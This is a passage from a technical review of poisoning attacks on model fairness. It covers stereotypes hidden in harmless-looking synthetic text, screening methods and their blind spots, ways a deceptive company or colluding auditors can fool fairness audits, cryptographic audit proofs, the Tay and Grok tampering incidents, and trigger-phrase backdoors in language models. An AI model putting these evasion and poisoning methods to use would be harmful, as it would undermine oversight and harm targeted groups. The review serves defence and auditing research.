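CleanGen's reference model in this test was unusually good because it was the clean model the adversary had started from. A defender who has that model could use it instead of the poisoned version, unless the poisoned version has an extra skill worth keeping.

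### Stereotypes carried by harmless-looking text

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) transmitted stereotypes through stories and computer code that never mention the targeted group. A "teacher" model with weakened safety training wrote the text, following a hidden instruction that stated the stereotype. Filters then removed any text that referred to the group, and the researchers fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Two content-safety models found no instance of the stereotype in the samples they checked.

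The proposed explanation starts from an approximation:

log p(reply | prompt, instruction) ≈ ⟨ψ(instruction), φ(prompt, reply)⟩

The right-hand side is the inner product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and reply. The instruction makes replies more likely when their vector points in the same direction as the instruction's vector. The vector for a story written under the instruction therefore tends to point slightly in that direction, even if the story is about something unrelated, such as zombies. Fine-tuning on one story has almost no effect, but fine-tuning on thousands adds up these small effects until the student behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction.

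Averaged over four stereotypes, stories raised the BBQ bias score by 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. Code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively, and mathematical solutions had no meaningful effect. These averages use the highest score each model reached during training, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. The largest increase was 46.3 points, for a stereotype about Muslims. All the scores for that stereotype are multiples of 1/82, so the test apparently had 82 questions, and the increase is a net change of 38 answers.

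The next table separates the teacher's weakened safety training from the instruction, for Llama students trained on stories.

| Teacher | Instruction stating the stereotype | Change in bias score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakened safety training | Yes | +21.6 |
| Weakened safety training | No | +4.7 |
| Ordinary | Apparently yes | −3.4 |
| Ordinary | No | +0.9 |

Cho and colleagues attribute about 78% of the effect to the instruction, but the instruction had no such effect with an ordinary teacher. The attack requires both the instruction and a particular kind of teacher, so assigning each a share of the effect makes little sense.

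It also works best when teacher and student come from the same model family. Stories written by Llama raised Mistral's average score by 6.6 points and lowered OLMo's by 2.7, whereas Mistral's own stories raised its score by 19.3. These results fit poorly with the explanation, which assumes that different families represent prompts and replies in roughly the same way. There were exceptions, such as Llama's stories raising the score for the Muslim stereotype by 23.2 points in the much larger Qwen3 32B.

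The paper reports almost no loss of general ability, with changes such as −0.12 and −0.03 "percentage points" on a science test. The test has more than 1,100 questions, so a change of 0.03 points would be about a third of one question. The figures are probably fractions, which would mean that Llama lost 12 percentage points in science and 9 in mathematics, a drop that a developer might well notice.

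All the fine-tuning data came from the biased teacher, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would persist if a developer mixed in clean data.

### Screening synthetic text

The same approximation suggests a way to screen text before training on it. If a teacher wrote the text under a biased instruction, adding that instruction should make the text more probable. For each reply, the screening method calculates

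w = log p(reply | prompt, stereotype) − log p(reply | prompt)

It repeats this with 20 neutral sentences of the same grammatical form, about volcanoes or owls for example, and compares the averages:

z = (average w for the stereotype − mean of the 20 neutral averages) / their standard deviation

The method flags the data set if z is above 3. If the stereotype's average is 0.05 and the neutral ones have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, then z = 4.

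It flagged 15 of the 24 biased data sets and none of the 12 neutral ones. With only 12 neutral sets, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Cho and colleagues say detection improves as the bias gets stronger, but there were striking exceptions.

| Data set | Increase in bias score | z | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama stories, religion | 46.3 | 10.8 | Yes |
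| OLMo stories, gender | 22.3 | 1.2 | No |
| Llama code, gender | 18.8 | 1.7 | No |
| Mistral code, religion | 2.4 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Mistral code, race | 1.1 | 5.7 | Yes |

The method can detect that a teacher wrote a text under a biased instruction, but detection poorly predicts how much harm the text will do.

A defender also has to guess which stereotype to test. These experiments used the teacher's exact instruction as the test sentence, but a real defender would not have that instruction. The scoring model must also match the model that generated the text. When the scoring model came from a different family, neutral data produced z values as high as 6.15. Someone who downloads text of unknown origin may be unable to meet either condition.

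### Whether ordinary fine-tuning also brings back bias

Researchers can attribute an increase in bias to an adversary only if they know what harmless fine-tuning would have done. The evidence on this is mixed. Taraghi and colleagues analysed 235 versions of four models, all fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. Methods that add adapters changed BBQ results relatively little, while methods that learn a prefix for the prompt more often made them worse. Qwen's results improved slightly on average. In a smaller experiment, fine-tuning on code mostly lowered fairness scores. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias in BERT, an older kind of language model.

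The subject of the fine-tuning data can matter more than fine-tuning itself. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 acceptable answers about choosing animals by sex, as farmers do in breeding. They then asked the models about gender equality among people, and another model judged the replies. The table gives the share of replies judged unacceptable, including those from models fine-tuned on harmless data about other subjects.

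| Model | Before | Animal selection | Data sharing | Physical risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

The researchers designed the animal data to resemble the test questions, so the result is better evidence that an adversary could do harm with individually unobjectionable records than that ordinary fine-tuning would. In a more natural test, they picked 391 existing Dolly records that involve choosing among options, such as which vehicle to avoid. Fine-tuning on these records increased unfair answers about groups of people more than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly records did.

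In a parallel experiment on privacy, adding general safety examples did not reliably prevent the damage, even when they outnumbered the original data four to one. Adding 50 good answers about the affected subject brought the rate back to its starting level, but this requires the developer to know which subject to protect.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes how harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals. *DataShield* (2026) attributes this to a general increase in compliance and finds that the model can still recognize harmful requests. Al Mamun and colleagues' result is more convincing because ordinary fine-tuning should have reduced refusals. They also compared groups within the same model, so a general change in its behaviour would largely cancel out.

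Cho and colleagues also had a good control, as neutral stories left the bias score almost unchanged. The dialect study by Abbas and colleagues is harder to interpret. They found that poisoned models produced racist replies to requests that clean models refused, including slurs absent from the poison. They describe the clean models in one place as only pre-trained, but their results table lists 4,000 clean fine-tuning records. If those models were not fine-tuned on Dolly, the poison may not have caused all of the lost refusals.

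Results from Taraghi and colleagues and from Bakman and colleagues show that fine-tuning can make a model less fair. But neither group measured bias at all three stages (before debiasing, after debiasing, and after harmless fine-tuning), so their results don't show how much of the earlier debiasing fine-tuning undoes.

### What changes without a constraint

| Study | Models | Poisoned share | Measure | Main result | General ability |
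| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbas and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Mistral 7B | 0.1–5% | Toxicity by dialect | Large but erratic increases | Not tested |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Llama, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Falcon | 0.1–12% | Difference in answer rates | Gaps of 0.23 to 0.38 at 1% | Preserved |
| Das and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B | 5–100% | Negativity on three topics | From 0.13 to an average of 0.48 at best (7B) | Mostly preserved |
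| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3 32B | 100% | BBQ bias score | Average increases of 16 to 25 points in the three smaller models | Probably reduced |

The targeted-refusal attack most resembles the attacks on classifiers, since a small share of the data harmed one group without reducing general performance. But it did not depend on the group being small, because a language model, unlike a classifier trained for equalized odds, has no measured rate to match. An adversary can therefore target men as easily as a minority.

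For the same reason, there is no fairness gap on the training data that could stay the same while the gap among users grows. The nearest equivalent is a good benchmark result that does not carry over to users. Triggers make this likely, because the harmful behaviour may appear only when the input involves a certain dialect, topic or ethnicity, and a test without such inputs will miss it.

The measures are also less settled than a true positive rate. Yahia and colleagues found that leaving Reddit out of the pre-training data moved race scores in opposite directions on two benchmarks. Ten models that differed only in their random seed varied by 4 percentage points overall on one benchmark, but by 19 on its questions about physical appearance. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four debiasing methods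 on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias often increased another. A change of a few points in a single category is therefore weak evidence of an attack, much weaker than a model refusing one group's questions while answering the same questions from another.

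## Audits that could detect an attack on fairness

An auditor can detect an attack by measuring the model's fairness gap on trusted data that the adversary could not access. This test is simple, but it needs a large sample, and a group's average can hide harm to some of its members. The test also assumes that the model's owner answers the auditor's queries honestly. When the owner is the adversary, the auditor can check the answers against private data, hide which answers will count, or demand cryptographic proofs. Each method requires the auditor to know or trust something beforehand.

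### Why held-out data are not enough

Developers commonly test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. If the adversary added records before the split, the held-out part contains the same mixture of genuine and added records. In the earlier set of 10,000 loans, where 100 added minority borrowers hid a gap of 0.20, a random fifth of the data has about 20 genuine qualified minority borrowers and 20 added ones. The model accepts 12 of the genuine borrowers and all 20 of the added ones. Its acceptance rate is then 32 of 40, or 0.80, the same as the majority's rate, so the gap in the held-out data is also zero.

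Trusted data would show the true rate of 0.60 if they are representative of the people the model serves and record groups and outcomes correctly. The outcomes needed to measure equal opportunity are hard to get, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid unless it approves some applicants at random and waits. Most of the audits below measure demographic parity, which doesn't require outcomes.

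### How many people a test needs

Suppose an auditor compares two true positive rates, p₁ and p₂, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The number of qualified people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 0.7 and 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. The last column below shows how many people the auditor would have to draw at random to find that many in a cell that makes up 1% of the population, such as the qualified minority borrowers in the loan example.

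| True positive rates | Qualified people per group | Random draws for a 1% cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 79 | 7,900 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 353 | 35,300 |
| 0.65 and 0.60 | 1,470 | 147,000 |
| 0.62 and 0.60 | 9,300 | 930,000 |

Sampling more people from the majority helps, but however many the auditor adds, telling 0.7 from 0.6 still requires about 188 qualified people from the minority. With only 100, the chance of detecting the difference is about 52%, even if the majority sample is large.

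Finding no significant gap is also weak evidence of fairness. With 353 people per group and equal measured rates, the 95% confidence interval for the gap still runs from about −0.07 to 0.07.

Auditing intersections of groups, such as minority women over 40, requires a larger sample because the groups are smaller and the auditor makes more comparisons. Five groups give ten pairs, and keeping the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% means testing each pair at the 0.5% level. That requires about 599 qualified people in every group. If one group's qualified members make up 0.2% of the population, the auditor would need to draw about 300,000 people at random to find 599 of them.

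Repeated testing has a similar effect. A lender that updates its model monthly and tests each version at the 5% level on new data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if every version is fair. Dividing the 5% among the twelve tests raises the number of qualified people needed per group from 353 to about 618 for each test, or about 7,400 a year if every test uses a fresh sample. Reusing the same people would require fewer people, but developers could gradually fit the model to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an audit that reuses its test data is unlikely to be secure once the model's owner has learned much about the data.

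### What a group average can hide

Suppose an attacked model rejects every qualified minority applicant from one postcode, which is home to 2% of all qualified minority applicants. The group's overall true positive rate falls from 0.70 to 0.686. To detect this by comparing groups, an auditor would need about 17,000 qualified people in each. A test within the postcode would need fewer than ten, but the auditor would have to know where to look. Auditors face the same problem with triggers planted in language models.

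An attack can also harm some members of a group without changing the group's overall rate. Suppose a minority has equal numbers of women and men, both with a true positive rate of 0.6. If an attack lowers the women's rate to 0.5 and raises the men's to 0.7, the minority's overall rate stays at 0.6. An auditor who has no data on sex can't detect this, however large the sample.

When the protected attribute itself is missing, auditors may have to guess it, for instance from surnames. Let e₀ be the share of the recorded minority who really belong to the majority, and e₁ the reverse. If the errors have nothing to do with the model's decisions, then

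measured gap = (1 − e₀ − e₁) × true gap

With error rates of 20% and 5%, a gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.075, and detecting it takes a sample about 1.8 times as large. Errors chosen by an adversary can do much more damage, as the earlier example from Celis and colleagues showed.

### Tracing the cause

A fairness gap on trusted data shows that something is wrong but not whether anyone attacked the model. Provenance records, which document who supplied each training record and when, narrow the search for the cause. The best evidence of their value is FLEA, whose guarantee depends on knowing which source supplied each record. But provenance records can't show that a supplier's data are true.

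Influence estimates measure how much a model would change if certain training records were removed. They can miss an attack spread over many ordinary-looking records. In the loan example, removing one of the 100 added borrowers lowers the minority's measured true positive rate by only 0.001, while removing all of them lowers it by 0.20. Auditors would therefore do better to test all of a supplier's records together, which again requires knowing each record's provenance. The experimental evidence for influence estimates, such as the test of SEVER described earlier, comes from filtering, not auditing.

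Auditors need a smaller sample if they compare a new model with an earlier one on the same trusted people, because differences between people no longer add noise. Suppose an update lowers the minority's true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.6. If every changed decision goes from acceptance to rejection, about 78 qualified minority members are enough. If 15% of them lose an approval and 5% gain one, auditors need about 155. The comparison may miss an attack that began before the earlier model was trained, or one spread over many updates that each change too little to detect, so auditors should keep an old reference model as well as the latest one. None of the poisoning experiments described so far tested such a comparison, and these figures show only its statistical advantage.

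### Checking answers against private knowledge

A company that knows its model is unfair, and recognises the auditor's questions, can change just those answers. It needs to change very few. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that passing a demographic-parity test takes at least

(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit

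changes. With 400 questions split equally between two groups, two changed answers can hide an excess gap of 0.01.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose asking the company questions whose correct answers the auditor already knows, reasoning that changing answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong. The auditor measures the fairness gap and the errors, and treats the company as dishonest if its answers are too far from the correct ones.

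The auditor's data must be private, which rules out public benchmarks. If the company knows the data, it can always pick answers that are fair and accurate enough to pass, assuming such answers exist. Otherwise, its best plan is to make its answers fair while changing as few as possible. Fairness interventions solve the same problem, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used four of them as attacks, including the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues.

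To calculate the chance of catching the company, they treat its n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. The correct answers are the centre of a ball of radius τ, which contains every set of answers the auditor would believe. Perfectly fair answers form a plane at distance δ from the centre. The company moves from its true answers to the nearest point on the plane, and the auditor catches it if that point is outside the ball. If the true answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the probability is

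P(caught) = 1 − (1/Wₙ) × [∫₀^arccos(δ/τ) sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2)]

where Wₙ is the same integral taken from 0 to π/2. (The paper has a minus sign before the last term, which can't be right, because for n = 2 and δ/τ = 0.5 it gives a probability of 1.16.) For δ/τ = 0.1, the chance is about 0.20 with 100 questions and 0.98 with 1,000. If the correct answers are themselves perfectly fair, δ is zero and the auditor never catches the company.

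The formula is probably too optimistic for large audits. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the calculation in effect assumes that the company's honest answers use up nearly all the permitted error. A more accurate model leaves the company room to manipulate its answers.

The experiments fit this explanation. They used US employment records and celebrity photographs, with 100 to 5,000 audit questions. Companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. For a model that recognises smiles, the unfairness a company could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other three settings shown, companies could still hide some unfairness even in large audits.

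### Hiding the audit among other questions

Godinot and colleagues keep the questions themselves secret from the company. Their oblivious audit has three steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of cases. The company records its model's answer to each one and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later.
2. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those answers without revealing which they are.
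3. The auditor calculates the gap on the subset.

The second step uses private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and 0 everywhere else. The company combines this list with its stored answers and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. Retrieving an answer took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one.

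The company now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with a safety margin in case the auditor happens to draw an unfavourable subset. To pass with probability 1 − β, it is enough to change

[true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/β)/n_min)] × N_min

answers, where n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit subset and the candidate set. To catch these changes, the auditor plants k canaries, cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from using the public service. If the company changes m of N answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability q, then

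P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q·m/N)^k

The table gives results for a company that hides half of its original gap, with q = 0.8 and 50 canaries. In the oblivious audit, the company wants an 80% chance of passing. HateDay is a collection of social media posts.

| Data and attribute | Changes, known audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Caught, known audit | Caught, oblivious audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
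| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These probabilities come from the formulas, not from observed audits, and they probably overstate the benefit. Godinot and colleagues prove that a certain number of changes is enough, but fewer might also be enough. In all seven of their settings, the safety margin exceeded the tolerance, so they counted the changes that would reduce the gap to zero. The ordinary formula for sampling error suggests that about 94 changes, rather than 156, would give the company its 80% chance on COMPAS. The auditor would then catch the company 75% of the time, not much more than the 68% for a known audit.

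A larger candidate set doesn't by itself make the company easier to catch. The company has to change more answers, but out of a larger total, and the chance of hitting a canary depends on the proportion changed. The auditor's advantage comes from the company's safety margin. A company that accepts roughly even odds of passing could skip the margin, and would then be no easier to catch than in a known audit.

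The HateDay result shows that an audit can give a small group little protection. The smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, so the company could hide half its gap by changing very few answers. Drawing equal numbers of candidates from each group would help. The candidate set must also represent the company's customers, because passing the audit is not evidence of fairness in cases outside that set.

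Some audits let the company choose the sample, which makes deception easier. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found that companies can often select data that look both fair and representative. They recommend that auditors draw large samples themselves.

### Several auditors, some of them dishonest

Hospitals or employers may each have too few cases to audit a model alone, and privacy rules may stop them from pooling records. They can still share, for each of two groups, how many people they asked the model about and how many of those got a positive decision. They can then calculate the overall demographic-parity gap from the totals.

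Some auditors may secretly work for the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) tested this risk with a language model that flagged 44% of comments about Muslims as toxic and 21% of comments about Christians. Two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones could lower the measured gap from 0.23 to below the tolerance of 0.05 by inventing counts.

Their defence splits the audit into rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's own earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps sampling from the same population, so the proportions should stay roughly constant. If an auditor reports s positive decisions among m new cases, and the earlier proportion was p, the deviation is

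z = (s − mp) / √(mp(1 − p))

The method calculates this deviation for the positive rate in each group and for the mix of groups. It takes the largest absolute deviation, S, capped at 8, and weights the new counts by 1/(1 + S)². If an auditor's positive rate jumps from 20% to 40% in 150 new cases, the deviation is 6.1 and the new counts get a weight of 0.02.

The next table covers audits of a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Each audit had 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, and the model was unfair in every case.

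| Way of combining counts | Unfair model passed | Average error in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple sum | 97% | 0.158 |
| Median | 24% | 0.135 |
| Trimmed mean | 41% | 0.090 |
| Weighting by consistency | 3% | 0.034 |

As in federated learning, the median and trimmed mean are flawed because honest auditors with unusual populations look like outliers. Even with no dishonest auditors, the median passed a moderately unfair model in 15% of runs. Weighting by consistency never passed the two more unfair models. For the model closest to fair, with a gap of 0.063, this method failed in 20% of runs when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest.

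All the dishonest auditors in these tests worked for the company but not with one another, and they adjusted their counts every round to cancel the honest reports. An auditor who reported the same false counts every round could be harder to stop, because the formula gives less weight to counts that vary. Chance variation alone reduces the average weight of honest counts to about 0.2, while false counts that never varied would keep a weight close to 1. A rough calculation suggests that one such auditor among 21 could get the moderately unfair model passed. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade this kind of check. They argue that such attackers would lose the ability to respond to honest reports, but the attackers may not need that ability.

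The protocol also assumes that the company answers auditors as it answers everyone else. It protects against false reports from auditors, while the two previous methods protect against false answers from the company.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its model or data. The company first publishes a commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the model but ties the company to it. The company can then prove that the committed model has a certain fairness gap on a specific data set, or that it produced a given decision.

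*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a proof about the decision they received. The proof shows that the model would decide the same way whatever the customer's protected attribute, as long as their other features changed by no more than a stated distance in total. On German credit data, producing a proof took an average of 1.17 minutes on an ordinary processor. The proof concerns individual fairness, which requires similar people to get the same decision, and reveals little about gaps between groups. For example, if a model rejected everyone from a mostly minority postcode, each of them could still receive a proof with a large distance.

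Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, address group fairness. The company sets a score threshold for each group and proves that the gap on its own calibration data is small enough. Later, each customer sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of their query and the answer. The company then proves that the gap across all its recorded answers is also within the limit. For a random sample of ν customers from each group, it also proves that the committed model gave the answer and that the record matches the fingerprint. If the company misstates the gap by g,

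P(caught) ≥ 1 − (1 − g/2)^ν

For g = 0.01, the chance of escaping detection is at most 0.7% with 1,000 customers per group, and about 5 in a billion with 3,800. (One passage in the paper gives the second figure for ν = 1,000, but it belongs to the larger sample.) Checking a logistic regression on 7,600 customers took about 83 minutes, and each customer's query took about a quarter of a second.

*FairZK* (2025) describes a faster approach that calculates fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, without a specific test set. The approach took 343 seconds to prove the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters.

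Proofs like these guarantee that the calculation is correct, but not that the data are accurate. A lender whose calibration data included the 100 added borrowers could prove in good faith that its equal-opportunity gap was zero. Franzese and colleagues reduce this risk by also measuring the gap among real customers, but they assume that customers report their details truthfully. To measure the equal-opportunity gap, the auditor would still need to know which customers would have repaid.

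A dishonest company can exploit the same weakness. If it knows the audit data before committing to a model, it can train one that behaves fairly on those data and differently elsewhere, and every cryptographic step will still be valid. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. They judged the other three resistant, including FairProof and OATH, the two that check real customers' queries.

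Their remedy is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh sample from the population. The company then proves its result on that sample. If the audit tests a limit on the error rate, a sample of 10,000 cases gives a model that exceeds the limit by more than 4 percentage points less than a 0.1% chance of passing. A fairness test needs enough people in each group, so auditing small groups still requires a large overall sample, even when nobody can cheat on the calculation.

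### What each audit would detect

"Special answers" means that the company answers the auditor differently from its customers.

| Audit | Gap caused by poisoned data | Harm on rare inputs | Special answers | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out training data | No | No | No | No corrupted records in the data |
| Trusted sample | Yes, if large enough | Only if sampled | No | Correct groups and outcomes |
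| Comparison with an earlier model | Yes, if the attack came later | Only if sampled | No | A clean earlier model |
| Private labelled data | Yes, if large enough | Only if sampled | Sometimes | The company doesn't know the labels |
| Oblivious audit | Yes, if large enough | Only if sampled | Sometimes | Representative candidates and unrecognised canaries |
| Several auditors | Yes, if large enough | Only if sampled | No | Dishonest auditors don't cooperate or stay consistent |
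| Proof for one customer's decision | No | Only if the decision depends on the protected attribute | Yes | A commitment made before deployment |
| Proof across customers' queries | Yes, for demographic parity | No | Yes | Truthful customers who don't collude with the company |
| Commitment followed by a fresh test | Yes, if large enough | Only if sampled | Yes, if customers can verify which model they get | Test data unknown to the company beforehand |

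## Evidence from deployed systems

There appears to be no public record of anyone attacking a fairness intervention in a deployed system. People have tampered with deployed chatbots so that the chatbots insulted particular groups or spread false claims about them, but these cases differ in important ways from the attacks studied in laboratories.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because few organisations would notice one. Some don't record protected attributes, and false records can hide a gap between groups from those that do. Anyone who finds a gap may take it for ordinary bias. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* makes this point about attackers who knowingly train a model on data that are already biased, and who could plausibly deny intent. Incident databases also miss unnoticed attacks, because they rely on people to report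 them. For example, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* uses a language model to classify reports that experts and members of the public send to the AI Incident Database.

### The nearest recorded cases

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, for which Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users coordinated to feed Tay abuse, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they said. Tay later used the same language unprompted with other people. Only these later messages are evidence of poisoning, because repeating a phrase on command requires no learning. Tay's attackers also wanted everyone to see the result, while an attack on a fairness constraint works best if it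 goes unnoticed.

On May 14, 2025, someone altered the standing instructions that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, receives with every conversation on X. The change involved no training data, but Grok began bringing up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, xAI said an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised checks to stop employees from making unreviewed changes, which suggests that an insider was responsible. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation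 for an incident in February. xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old text, while a company with a poisoned model may have to retrain it. The incident concerned what Grok told everyone about a group, not how well it served that group's members.

Lists of poisoning incidents can overstate how many have occurred. A memo by INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, presents four prominent "real-world" cases, but two are research demonstrations, one on web data sets and one on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The other two are Tay and the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) classifies poisoning of Chinese language models as an incident, but the harms it lists are mainly misinformation and misleading recommendations.

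The closest match to the partner company in the loan example comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, an anonymous survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022). One respondent reported that a partner's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort, harming the models". These employees had legitimate access to the labels and a motive to corrupt them. Whether the errors harmed any particular group is unknown.

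### What practitioners report

That survey had 139 respondents who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five described altered inputs to a trained model, and two described poisoning. Attacks and accidents were sometimes hard to tell apart. One respondent described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one malware family had dominated the training data and made a model worse, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

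About half the respondents thought an attack on their systems in the next year was unlikely, and 17% thought it was likely. When asked why poisoning mattered, three mentioned that it could introduce bias. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), by contrast, calls poisoning the most feared threat to machine learning. Such fear cannot establish how common attacks are, and neither can a survey of volunteers or interviews with a few companies.

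A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners who could access their training data. Outsiders had no access according to 72% of them, while 7% said the data were public. Employees and clients counted as insiders, so the 72% includes companies where people like the sabotaging labellers could do harm.

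Many companies whose final data set was closed still collected some of it from public sources, where an outsider could have altered it first. Of all the companies surveyed, 30% used no public data, 20% took some but less than 10% of their data from public sources, and no more than 11% took between 10% and 30%. Yet of the 16 research papers on poisoning that the survey used for comparison, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more.

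This mismatch is less reassuring for fairness than for accuracy, because 1% of the records was enough to hide a gap of 0.20 in the earlier set of 10,000 loans. The share of each cell that an attacker can reach matters most, and neither survey measured it.

Of the 271 respondents, 48% also fine-tuned models from third parties. This exposes them to attackers who publish poisoned models or adapters. Such attackers don't need access to the company's own data.

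### Buying and editing web data

Web data are easier to tamper with. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets whose publishers distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys one can choose what later downloaders receive from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

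The researchers bought several domains from each of ten collections and counted the requests to them over six months. They served no images, but could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia taken on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if someone reverts the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this, and they expect limits on editing and bans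 on abusive accounts to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a collection. In one data set, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was using it only to serve advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a sample of the domains with altered images and found no sign of an attack. PromptRiskDB accordingly labels the domain attack an exercise, not an incident.

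Six of the collections now include a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, so a downloader can discard any that have changed. This check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in an older collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the others.

Poisoning web data is a risk for image and language models trained on it, but it doesn't give an outsider access to a lender's repayment records. An attacker can choose which domains to use by the captions attached to their images, including captions about a particular group. Carlini and colleagues tested attacks meant to make models misclassify objects or falsely flag content as explicit, but they did not test for harm to groups.

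### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that training larger language models on more text gave almost no protection against a fixed number of poisoned documents, even though those documents made up a smaller share of the text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

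The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In another test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The result probably extends to some of the discriminatory behaviour described earlier, such as refusing requests that mention a chosen group, because the group's name can act as a trigger. But nobody has tested that at this scale, and the behaviour that was tested, producing gibberish, is simple to learn. The result doesn't apply to attacks on a measured fairness gap. To move a cell's true positive rate by a given amount, an attacker must add records in proportion to the genuine ones, so if a lender has ten times as many qualified minority borrowers, the attacker must add ten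 times as many false ones.

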